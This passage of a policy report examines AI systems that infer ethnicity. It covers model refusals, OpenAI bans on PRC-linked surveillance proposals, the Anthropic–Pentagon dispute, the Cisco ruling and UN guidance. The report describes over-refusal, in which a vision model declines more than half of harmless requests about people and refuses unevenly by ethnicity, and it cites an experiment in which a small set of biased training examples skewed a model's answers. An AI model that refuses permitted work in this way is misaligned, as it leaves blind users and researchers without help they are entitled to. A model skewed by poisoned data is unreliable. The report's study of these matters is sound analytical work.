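A broad policy can cover such cases without anyone detecting an ethnic purpose. Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to build or improve tools for the kinds of surveillance it bans, whoever the target is. A model that followed this rule could decline to program a system for tracking people even if the request never mentioned a minority. It might also refuse legitimate security work, so Anthropic exempts activities such as authorised security research and fraud detection that people have agreed to.

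### Models that do not refuse

Datta and colleagues also gave their edit requests to Qwen, an open-weight image model from China, which carried out all of them. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave out the filters a company would add.

People can also retrain a model. In a separate experiment, Liao and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 100 biased questions and answers about a company or its product, mixed with 100 neutral ones on other subjects. The share of negative answers LLaVA-1.5 gave about its target rose from 7 to 85 per cent on average across five targets, while its answers about other companies hardly changed. The experiment shows that a small number of examples can change a model's answers, though it did not test refusals.

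A dedicated face classifier has no refusals to remove, because it cannot process an objection, a policy or an explanation of the purpose.

No public evidence links the systems in Xinjiang, Shanghai or St Petersburg to a general chat model. Most of the Chinese documents that mention Uyghur detection date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A police force with its own suppliers and thousands of labelled faces has little reason to send its pictures to an American company that could read the requests and cut off its access.

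Refusals matter more when the person asking has few resources. A landlord may want to know which applicants belong to a minority, or an armed group may have a list of names but nobody who can sort it by ethnicity. A general model makes this work much easier, and a refusal could stop or at least slow them. Refusals also matter more when the targets belong to small ethnic groups, for which nobody has yet built a classifier.

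### The cost of refusing too much

Blind people are among those who lose help when models refuse to describe anyone. Galileo notes that GPT-4V powered a feature in Be My Eyes, an app that describes pictures and surroundings to blind users. If such an app used a model that refused as often as Phi-3.5-Vision did, it would refuse to answer more than half of the questions about people, and would refuse most often when the person looked Asian.

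Refusals would also hinder the research on discrimination and under-representation that depends on inferred ethnicity. A medical researcher may need to sort photographs of skin conditions by skin colour to check whether a diagnostic tool works for everyone.

Uneven refusals can also distort a study without anyone noticing. Suppose a researcher asks Phi-3.5-Vision to describe 1,000 pictures of Asian people and 1,000 of Middle Eastern people. At the rates in the table, the model would describe about 353 of the first group and 509 of the second. Asian people would make up half the pictures but only 41 per cent of the descriptions.

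Developers can avoid some refusals of harmless requests without making their models less safe. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless ones. This works when harmful and harmless requests differ in a way the model can learn to recognise. But if a bias audit and a police alert use exactly the same question, better training cannot help the model tell them apart.

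### Making access depend on purpose

Companies could allow ethnic inference for some purposes and block it for others, and their policies already do this in part. Anthropic does not rule out aggregated or anonymised analysis unless it is used for surveillance or another banned purpose. That seems to allow a study of the ethnic make-up of a parliament, but not a list of the people in a town who belong to a minority.

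Anthropic lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A similar programme could let bias auditors and medical researchers use functions that a model refuses to other users. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards when it grants an exception, and Google can make exceptions for scientific or educational work.

A model cannot verify a user's claim to be a researcher, so the company has to do it before giving access. A large university can pass this check more easily than a freelance journalist or a minority organisation in a country where contact with a foreign company is dangerous. Such journalists and organisations may have the best reasons to investigate a government.

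Limiting the output would reduce the need for trust. A service could label the names in a dataset internally and return only each group's share, as long as the dataset was large enough that the shares did not expose individuals. This would be enough for many studies of representation or lending, but of little use to someone trying to find individual members of an ethnic group. It would not help researchers who need to check individual labels for errors.

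Refusals without such exceptions would probably hinder honest users more than dishonest ones. A university researcher may have to follow the company's terms and explain the method to an ethics committee, while someone planning to persecute a minority can switch to an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

### Friction, signals and a stated norm

Refusals are still worth having, mainly because many people who might select others by ethnicity are neither determined nor well equipped. An employer who asks a chatbot to pick out applicants with foreign-sounding names may give up when it declines. The same refusal would only slightly inconvenience a police force with a budget and a supplier.

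A forbidden request can also alert the company that runs the model. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page says that the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, and Anthropic's policy allows it to warn users, limit their access or cut them off. OpenAI has banned accounts linked to surveillance projects. The alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and after a refusal, a user may move to a system where no company can see the requests.

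The written rules have some value even where models do not follow them reliably. When a company has publicly banned racial categorisation, journalists and employees can show that its product breaks the ban, and the company cannot easily call the feature normal. This works best when the wording is specific. Critics can cite less from Google's policy than from Anthropic's, because Google's does not mention race or ethnicity.

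A refusal can also later serve as evidence. An official who gets the same labels from another system after being told that the request is discriminatory will find it harder to claim that nobody noticed the ethnic purpose. Courts require proof of conscious intent in persecution cases, and a saved conversation could help provide it.

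## Controls on who may obtain and use the systems

An AI system's refusal depends on the contents of a single conversation. Suppliers and governments can also consider who the customer is when deciding who gets an account, what the contract allows and whether to sell at all. These controls can detect a purpose that isn't apparent from any single request. They are weakest against states, which can run software where the supplier can't monitor it and punish suppliers that object.

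### The Uyghur travel-warning proposal

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a ChatGPT user who was probably connected to a Chinese government entity. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the user wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. OpenAI found no definition of "high-risk".

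Such a tool could get a person's ethnicity, as listed on their identity card, from police records and their destination from the booking. It would not have to infer ethnicity from a face or a voice. The idea was realistic, since Shanghai's Songjiang district already had a system that reports Uyghurs who come to the city.

The user asked ChatGPT for a general proposal, not for help building the tool. OpenAI therefore could not confirm what technology the user had in mind, or whether any Chinese authority had used such a tool. It also does not say whether ChatGPT had written the proposal before the ban. If it had, the user could keep the text. The case is fairly good evidence that someone with official connections wanted ethnic travel alerts, but weak evidence that the ban prevented any such alerts.

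Other users banned at the time also typically asked for help designing or advertising monitoring tools, and did the monitoring elsewhere. One wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would look for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CNN that the Chinese Communist Party had long been watching its population and now hoped AI would make it "a little bit better" at doing so.

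### Tools that run on another company's model

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes an earlier case in which the banned users had another model. A group of accounts, probably from China, used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool found calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed them to the Chinese authorities. The group also used ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots, some of them of announcements for Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

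Someone used one account to debug code that seemed to belong to the tool. The code mostly referred to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and ran it through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not tell whether, how or where anyone had used the code. The group lost ChatGPT's help with programming and advertising when OpenAI banned the accounts, but the tool itself did not depend on ChatGPT.

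In a case described in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The users did not mention ethnicity, and "key persons" could mean anyone the police choose to put on a list.

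### How companies find such users

Much of this activity looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the misuse the company sees in a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website. The company says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests. In the "Peer Review" case, the signs included prompts in Chinese and activity that matched business hours in mainland China. In the 2026 case, they included the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location, and vocabulary typical of China's public security system.

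Such signs can also point to the wrong people. A Uyghur activist in China might write in Chinese, use a VPN and translate the same protest announcements. Language and location are proxies for nationality, so a company that relied on them alone would be selecting its customers by origin. OpenAI had stronger evidence in these cases, such as pitches that named Chinese embassies among the recipients.

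### What threat reports cannot show

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts. This total covers scams, hacking and propaganda as well as surveillance. It does not show what share of the misuse OpenAI found, and a rise could mean either more misuse or better detection.

The users OpenAI finds may also be unusually careless, because a proposal with "Uyghur" in its title is easier to spot than one about "key persons". A ministry that runs its own model will never appear in OpenAI's figures. OpenAI calls its Chinese cases a "limited snapshot" and says they looked like the work of individuals, without signs of large-scale adoption by institutions.

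AI companies could roughly estimate how many networks they miss by comparing lists of those they have found. Suppose one company finds 40 networks, another independently finds 30, and six are on both lists. The first company has found six of the second company's 30, or 20 per cent. If it finds 20 per cent of all networks, there are about 200 in total. The true number would be higher if both companies tend to catch the same careless users, and the estimate excludes groups that use neither company's models. Companies already share some of the necessary information. For example, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

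Banned users may also return. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a propaganda group, probably from Russia, that came back after an earlier ban. Although the company blocks access from North Korea, it found and banned Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled that of North Korean hackers. It could not establish who was using them.

### What a contract can control

A supplier can check a customer's identity before a sale, write limits into the contract, log what the customer does and cut off access if the customer breaks the limits. Some of these controls depend on where the software runs. OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so it can examine requests and close accounts. A company that delivers a model to run on the customer's own systems may not be able to do either.

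Anthropic's work for the US military is an example of the second arrangement. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used a version of Claude for national security customers since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what Anthropic could and could not control.

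| Control | What it needs | Claude on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | The supplier knows who the users are | The department gets Claude through partner companies, and its contractors also build Claude into their products |
| Limit on use | A clause in the contract | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |
| Logging | The supplier can read the records | Software scores each request for risk, but Anthropic sees neither the requests nor the scores |
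| Cut-off | The supplier can switch the system off | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery |

The court called the limit on use "purely contractual". If an analyst had used Claude to sort Americans by ethnicity, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the department, a whistleblower or the press. The department can hardly let a private company read classified requests, but the contract then depends on the department choosing to follow it, unless an independent inspector can examine the logs.

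Checking the customer's identity adds little when the customer is a well-known government department. In this case, the department did most of the vetting, spending 18 months examining Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

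Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. He said the department would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from sensitive contracts. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department made the designation formal on 3 March.

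Anthropic argued for the surveillance limit on the technical ground that Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Its legal argument was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law was not written to address. Before AI, for instance, officials who lawfully held millions of scattered records might not have had the staff to combine them. A model can do that work with far fewer people, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it used to.

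The department replied that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, an under secretary, objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them whenever it needed an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

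The department's supporters make a stronger version of this argument that does not depend on suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. A commander may not know during an operation whether a task counts as mass surveillance under the company's definition. There is also the democratic objection that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company.

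This objection is reasonable where courts and a free press constrain the government, but much weaker for ethnic selection in an authoritarian state. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit a Uyghur alert wherever national law allows one, and the Chinese police wrote such alerts into their tenders.

Even Anthropic's two limits would cover only part of the problem. Neither mentions ethnicity, and the surveillance limit protects only Americans, so selecting members of a minority abroad would not breach it. Singling out a small group within the United States might not breach it either.

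Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. OpenAI says that it too limits mass domestic surveillance. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the agreed safeguards were "safety theater", an opinion that outsiders cannot easily test.

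### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. It also found that Anthropic did not fit one law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

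The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. On 25 September it ruled two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, that the department could exclude Claude. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in the department's systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

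On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November the request was still pending and the exclusion remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

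Neither court was asked to decide whether a supplier should limit surveillance. The California judge, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department is free to choose another AI supplier. So a complete victory would protect Anthropic from punishment but would not require the government to accept its terms.

The punishment still matters to other suppliers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while its 2025 agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company with less money and fewer other customers may decide not to ask for limits.

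### Export controls

CERD advises companies not to sell high-risk systems, but a government can forbid the sale. The US export blacklist, which has included Dahua since 2019, did not stop the company from selling cameras in Europe in 2023. Hikvision's minority-recognition cameras were still on sale that year, with chips from the American company Nvidia, according to The China Project. These reports do not show how much business the suppliers lost because of the restrictions or when Hikvision bought the chips.

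Export controls work best when the buyer cannot make the product at home, and China now depends less on foreign suppliers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), which concerned an earlier Chinese surveillance system, the plaintiffs said that Chinese engineers had lacked the expertise to build it, so the authorities invited American companies to submit designs and chose Cisco, a maker of network equipment, in 2001. If that is true, an export ban could have delayed the system considerably. A ban on exporting finished systems would have achieved much less by 2018, when software from the Chinese company Megvii had passed a test for Uyghur alerts on Huawei's equipment.

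A ban on components may still hinder those it targets, but a chip that runs an ethnicity classifier can run almost any other image software, so the exporter may not be able to tell what the chip is for. Open-weight models are even harder to control because there is no sale to ban.

Governments also have to want to stop the trade. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) cites an investigation by Sherman's own news agency, the Associated Press, which found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state and that both Republican and Democratic administrations had encouraged them.

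### The Cisco case

Suppliers may also refuse to provide a system if victims can sue them. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. Falun Gong is not an ethnic group, but the same legal question would arise if an American company adapted a system to find Uyghurs.

The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's marketing promised to tailor the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, to the campaign against Falun Gong. They said that its engineers, working from the United States, then built software that analysed patterns of internet use to identify individual believers, and that Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with face recognition. The plaintiffs also said that officials used information from the system, including details about their relatives, to force them to renounce their beliefs. The Supreme Court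 had to assume that these allegations were true, because the case had never reached a trial.

According to Sherman, Cisco claimed in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify more than 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a law from 1789 that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over violations of international law. On 23 June 2026 the court ruled against them by six votes to three. The majority reasoned as follows:

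1. The statute gives courts the power to hear certain cases, but does not itself give victims a right to sue.
2. In 2004, in a case called Sosa, the court had suggested that judges might create such rights in rare circumstances. It had never actually done so.
3. Creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, and judges must leave it to Congress if there is even one good reason to.
4. These cases always supply a reason, because they affect foreign policy. Congress has also passed a narrower law, the Torture Victim Protection Act.
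5. Courts therefore cannot create any new rights of this kind, and nobody can sue a company for helping with a violation.

One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued the two executives under the torture law. That law applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture, and the court held that this does not include people who only help others commit it. Eight of the nine justices agreed with that result.

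Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, rejected the claim about foreign policy. She pointed out that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, that the defendant was an American company, and that China had not objected to the lawsuit. She thought judges should weigh the diplomatic risk case by case. Her approach seems to fit the facts of the Cisco case better, but it does not resolve the majority's separate point that only Congress may create a right to sue.

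### What the ruling means for suppliers that customise

Customisation was central to the case against Cisco, and would have been just as central to a case over Uyghur detection, because a company that builds a function to find members of one group can hardly claim not to know its purpose. Since the ruling, victims cannot use either law to sue a supplier for aiding abuses, even with clear proof of customisation.

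The court did not say that such customisation is lawful. Cisco did not dispute before the Supreme Court that international law recognises liability for aiding torture and crimes against humanity. Congress could still give victims a right to sue, and the majority wrote that "other international actors" might offer a remedy.

Opinions differ on how much protection victims have lost. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* notes that such suits were expensive to defend and could last for years whatever their merits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* objects that federal courts can no longer effectively examine the claims against Cisco.

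The old law was a slow and uncertain safeguard, since the Falun Gong members spent 15 years in court without a trial. But it put some pressure on companies. The majority itself noted that few plaintiffs had won a final judgment, but many more had obtained large settlements, some worth millions of dollars. An American company considering a custom function for a foreign police force now has one less reason to refuse.

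The ruling in the Cisco case changes very little for Chinese suppliers such as Hikvision, Dahua and Megvii, because the Supreme Court had already decided in 2018 that victims could not sue foreign corporations under the Alien Tort Statute. It most affects American companies that sell chips, software or engineering help to such suppliers or directly to the police.

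## What treaty bodies and international law require

Victims can no longer use the Alien Tort Statute to sue American suppliers for aiding abuses abroad, but governments still have duties under international law. The most relevant treaty is the 1965 UN convention against racial discrimination, whose "purpose or effect" test covers ethnic selection rules. Most states have ratified it, including China, Russia, India, Brazil, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

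### The convention and its committee

Article 2 of the convention obliges states not to discriminate, to make their public authorities comply, and to end racial discrimination by private individuals and organisations. Article 5 guarantees equality in rights such as work, housing and freedom of movement, and Article 6 requires effective remedies for victims.

CERD, a committee of 18 independent experts, monitors the 182 states that had ratified the convention when Moeckli (2022), in *General Recommendation No. 36 (2020) on Preventing and Combating Racial Profiling*, described its work. It cannot fine a government or order the police to switch off a system. What it can do is:

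- review reports from states and publish its findings, known as concluding observations
- issue general recommendations that explain how it interprets the convention
- respond to urgent situations between reviews through an early-warning procedure
- consider complaints from individuals, if the state concerned has accepted this procedure.

Police could use an ethnic alert for years before CERD asked about it, because reviews are infrequent and many states report late. At its August 2026 session, CERD examined four countries (Finland, Honduras, India and Kuwait), according to UN Geneva (2026). With three such sessions a year, it would need about 15 years to examine all 182 states parties. A 2025 CERD list includes a report that Uganda had just submitted, 20 years late.

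Moeckli, a law professor in Zurich, calls general recommendations "authoritative guidance" that does not legally bind states. States and complainants often cite them, and courts occasionally do. *Guidance at a critical moment* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2020) recounts that when CERD was drafting its recommendation on racial profiling, Japan reminded it that the text could not change the convention. A government may therefore dispute CERD's interpretation of its duties, but the duties come from the treaty. A police alert for Uyghurs would breach Article 2 even if CERD had never written about algorithms.

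### Profiling "to any degree"

CERD's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* covers the police and other law enforcement. Paragraph 18 defines racial profiling as "relying, to any degree, on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin" to decide whom to investigate or who is involved in crime. Under paragraph 19, profiling may include surveillance, raids, border checks and immigration decisions.

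The words "to any degree" matter most for risk scores. Suppose the police investigate anyone who has at least 50 points, and belonging to a minority adds 10. If two people each have 45 points for other reasons and one of them belongs to the minority, only that person reaches the threshold. Under CERD's definition this is racial profiling, even though the police never investigate anyone because of ethnicity alone.

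The definition also weakens the defence of the Dutch police in Roermond, who said that an Eastern European licence plate "by itself was never enough" to attract attention. It does not settle the case, because a plate is a proxy for national origin and the definition does not mention proxies. The convention's own test is more useful because it covers rules with a discriminatory effect.

Moeckli considers CERD's definition of racial profiling too broad. Other human rights bodies define profiling as using race or ethnicity without an objective reason. CERD mentions this condition in paragraph 13 but leaves it out of its own definition. Police who use a witness's description of a man's skin colour to look for him would therefore be profiling him, and so would an officer who types a suspect's race into a camera search. The objection is fair, because looking for one described suspect is very different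 from suspecting everyone of the same ethnicity. But an exception for objective reasons would be easy to abuse, because a government that orders ethnic alerts can usually cite terrorism or illegal immigration.

### Data, faces and DNA

In paragraph 32, CERD lists four problems with the data behind profiling systems:

- They include ethnicity or another protected characteristic.
- They include proxies, such as postcodes in segregated cities.
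- They are biased against a group, for instance because the police arrested too many of its members in the past.
- They are of poor quality, meaning badly selected, incomplete, incorrect or out of date.

An auditor could use this list to check a system that a police force bought in good faith. It is less useful when someone has put the ethnic label or proxy in the system on purpose to select people by ethnicity.

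Paragraph 35 is the closest CERD comes to describing software that labels a stranger's ethnicity. It covers the use of face recognition and surveillance "to track and control specific demographic groups". CERD warns that live face recognition may let governments record the movements of large numbers of people, possibly on the basis of protected characteristics. However, it describes face recognition as a way to identify individuals and does not separately discuss software that labels ethnicity.

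The corresponding advice, in paragraph 59, is mostly about errors. States should assess the effect on human rights before they use face recognition, and should consider a trial period, supervised by an independent body that reflects the diversity of the population, to reduce misidentification and profiling by skin colour. An alert that accurately flagged people's ethnicity would pass a check for misidentification, so stopping it would depend on how seriously the supervisors took profiling.

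CERD uses its strongest language about DNA. In paragraph 36, it says that there are "no direct linkages" between people's DNA and their ethnicity or nationality, and it condemns DNA profiling by states and police, especially at borders. Taken literally, this would also condemn matching a suspect's DNA to DNA from a crime scene, which CERD probably did not intend.

If the condemnation rests on the lack of a direct link, it will seem less convincing as software gets better at estimating ancestry. A safer reason to condemn the practice would be what authorities can do to the people they select.

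### Safeguards before and after a purchase

CERD's recommendations to states cover the whole life of a police system, from the contract to compensation for victims.

| Safeguard | Paragraph | What it could prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that prohibit racial discrimination | 43 | Tenders that ask for an ethnicity label | Tenders from an authority that wants the label and writes its own terms |
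| A defined purpose and limits before purchase | 58 | Later use of a general system for ethnic searches | A purpose as vague as "counter-terrorism" |
| Impact assessment that includes affected groups | 60 | Proxies that nobody had noticed | Systems in places where the group cannot speak freely |
| Access to the code for researchers and civil society | 60 | Hidden labels and scoring rules | A rule that exists only in a user's settings or typed search |
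| Public disclosure of the system and its data | 61 | Secret use | Officers' choice of whom to scan |
| Independent oversight | 62 | Continued use of a system with discriminatory results | Governments that control the overseers |
| Remedies, including collective claims | 24 and 40 | Repeated abuse without consequences | Cases where victims never learn that software selected them |

CERD wants the impact assessment done before a state develops or acquires a system "wherever possible", and at the very least before and during use. That minimum allows a police force to sign the contract before the assessment, and by then critics may be too late to stop the system, as they were in St Petersburg.

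Access to code would have helped auditors in Roermond, where the police kept their scoring rules secret. It would reveal much less about software that searches video using typed descriptions, because the same code can find a lost child or everyone wearing a headscarf. Auditors would also need the search logs, which CERD does not ask for.

### The advice not to sell

Paragraph 67 is the most important for deliberate ethnic selection. In it, CERD advises that companies "should not sell or deploy an algorithmic profiling system" if the risk of discrimination or other human rights violations is too high or impossible to mitigate, for example because of "the nature of a planned or foreseeable use by a State".

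A supplier that follows this advice has to consider the customer as well as the product. Better training data or a fairer error rate cannot make a Uyghur alert safe, because the danger lies in what the police plan to do with it, so the supplier has to refuse the sale. The harm is also "foreseeable" to a company that bids for a tender naming Uyghurs. The company knows from the tender what the software is for, so it cannot use the common excuse that it sells the same product to shops elsewhere.

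The advice not to "deploy" such systems applies to companies that also operate them, as Hikvision does in Xinjiang. CERD does not say what a company should do about software it has already delivered, though ending updates and technical support would fit the aim of the paragraph.

The main weakness is that companies assess their own risk. CERD does not define "too high", and asks only that companies be open to independent audits. The convention binds states, so a company that ignores paragraph 67 does not violate the convention. CERD asks states to address this with regulations and codes of conduct (paragraphs 63 and 64), but in paragraph 66 it tells them only to "encourage" companies to check their effect on human rights. The advice becomes enforceable when a government writes it into export law, or a customer or investor writes it into a contract.

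Paragraph 67 also has a drafting error that could confuse a company trying to follow it. It refers to paragraph 27 for the list of data problems, but paragraph 27 is about hate speech, and the list is in paragraph 32.

### When the state wants the discriminatory result

CERD wrote mainly for governments that want to avoid discrimination but might cause it by accident. It warns of a "real risk of algorithmic bias", and most of its advice begins with "States should". That approach is less suited to China's police ministry than to a police force that has bought a biased crime prediction tool. The ministry's 2017 draft standard called for "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" recognition, so it required the discrimination that CERD wants procurement terms to prohibit.

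The recommendation still has some use against such a state. Critics who rely on its definition do not have to prove that the software makes mistakes, because any use of ethnicity meets the definition, however accurate the system is. Foreign suppliers can also cite paragraph 67 when they turn down an order.

CERD's text is harder to apply to general-purpose models. CERD adopted it in November 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its definition of algorithmic profiling covers any computerised technique for finding trends, patterns or correlations in data, which is broad enough to include a chatbot that sorts names by ethnicity. But the chatbot becomes a profiling system only when someone uses it as one, so its developer would have to apply paragraph 67 to particular customers and uses. The developer of an open-weight model has no customers to turn away and could only decide whether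 to release the model.

Private users mostly fall outside the recommendation. CERD limits its analysis to law enforcement in paragraph 12, and in paragraph 64 it asks states for only general rules on how businesses develop and use algorithms. A landlord who uses a chatbot to pick out minority applicants would not be committing "racial profiling" in CERD's sense. The convention still covers the case because it obliges states to prohibit discrimination by private persons, but the applicant would need a national law to rely on.

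### Williams Lecraft v. Spain

A case that involved no software established that police cannot justify selecting people by ethnicity by saying that ethnicity predicts something else. Rosalind Williams Lecraft was born in the United States and became a Spanish citizen in 1969. In December 1992, after she got off a train in Valladolid with her husband and son, a police officer asked to see her identity card and asked nobody else on the platform. By her account, he said that he had to check people like her because many of them were illegal immigrants, and that he was under orders to check "coloured people" in particular.

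She lost in the Spanish courts, where the Constitutional Court found in 2001 that the police had used race "merely as indicating a greater probability that the person concerned was not Spanish". An operator could defend an ethnicity classifier the same way, by arguing that the label is only statistical evidence of where someone comes from.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, rejected that argument in *Williams Lecraft v. Spain* (2009). It accepted that checks to control illegal immigration serve a legitimate purpose, but held that the authorities must not treat physical or ethnic characteristics "by themselves" as a sign that someone may be in the country illegally, or carry out checks that target only people with such characteristics. It found a violation of the right to equality before the law and said that Spain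 owed Williams Lecraft a remedy, including a public apology. Two members dissented, but only because she had waited almost six years before complaining.

Two parts of the decision would help someone selected by an ethnic alert. The committee did not require proof of a written order, because the officer had selected by skin colour and the courts had approved. It also did not ask whether the officer had been hostile or rude.

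The decision is less helpful against risk scores. The committee found that the police had singled her out "solely" because of her racial characteristics, which were the "decisive factor" in their suspicion. A government could argue that a score with 20 inputs never depends solely on one of them. A lawyer could reply that ethnicity was decisive for the person in the earlier example, whose score rose from 45 to 55 because of the 10 points for ethnicity. CERD's later phrase "to any degree" avoids this dispute because it also covers partial reliance on ethnicity.

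Spain's practice seems to have changed little. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Zeshan Muhammad v. Spain* says the Constitutional Court's 2001 reasoning apparently remains official doctrine. In the Muhammad case, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2022 that states must investigate claims of racially motivated identity checks. But according to a summary from the University of Milano-Bicocca, it also held that neither the person's own claim nor statistics about police practice are enough to prove that a check was racially motivated. A saved alert labeled "Uyghur" would be much stronger proof than either, but a face scan that an officer chose to make would leave no such record.

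### Guidance from other international bodies

CERD and the Human Rights Committee each interpret the treaty that gives them their mandate. Other UN experts and offices get their mandates from political bodies, and their reports on AI have less authority than those interpretations. But the reports are newer than CERD's recommendation and fill some of its gaps.

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, appointed Ashwini K.P. as the UN special rapporteur on racism, an independent expert role. In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024), she lists intentional discrimination as one of four ways AI contributes to racism, alongside bad data, poor design and a lack of accountability. She also says that states have a duty to act whether or not the discrimination is intentional. A government therefore cannot excuse the use of a proxy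 for ethnicity by saying the effect was unintended.

She recommends legally binding human rights assessments and asks states to consider banning systems with unacceptable risks. She also opposes exceptions that could permit racial discrimination, and criticises the EU AI Act's exceptions for policing and migration. But most of her examples are about biased results in policing, health care and schools, and her advice to companies does not repeat CERD's call to refuse a sale.

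The UN human rights office published a report on states' duties in June 2026. According to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE, the report applies to welfare, migration, border control and military AI as well as policing. It would therefore cover a system like the Dutch childcare-benefit model, which CERD's text on policing does not. Where a state cannot effectively reduce the risks, the office says it should refrain from using the system or prohibit its use.

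The office also recommends public registers of government AI systems and wants states to regulate the data brokers and infrastructure providers behind them. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* adds that states should remove legal barriers such as excessive claims of trade secrecy. This would help outsiders examine scoring rules that a supplier wants to keep confidential. The office asks states to look for harm to whole groups as well as to individuals, which is useful for detecting ethnic selection because each stop may seem minor on its own.

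The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, did most for people who have to prove discrimination. Its member governments adopted Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) in March. The text is not binding. It describes discrimination by proxy explicitly, as the use of seemingly neutral information that correlates with a protected characteristic. It asks states to consider:

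- giving equality bodies the right to test AI systems
- letting groups of victims sue together
- shifting the burden of proof, notably when a supplier or user took no steps against bias.

Shifting the burden of proof could matter a great deal, because a driver in Roermond could hardly have shown which features had raised the car's score, while the police could have done so easily. Governments should also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

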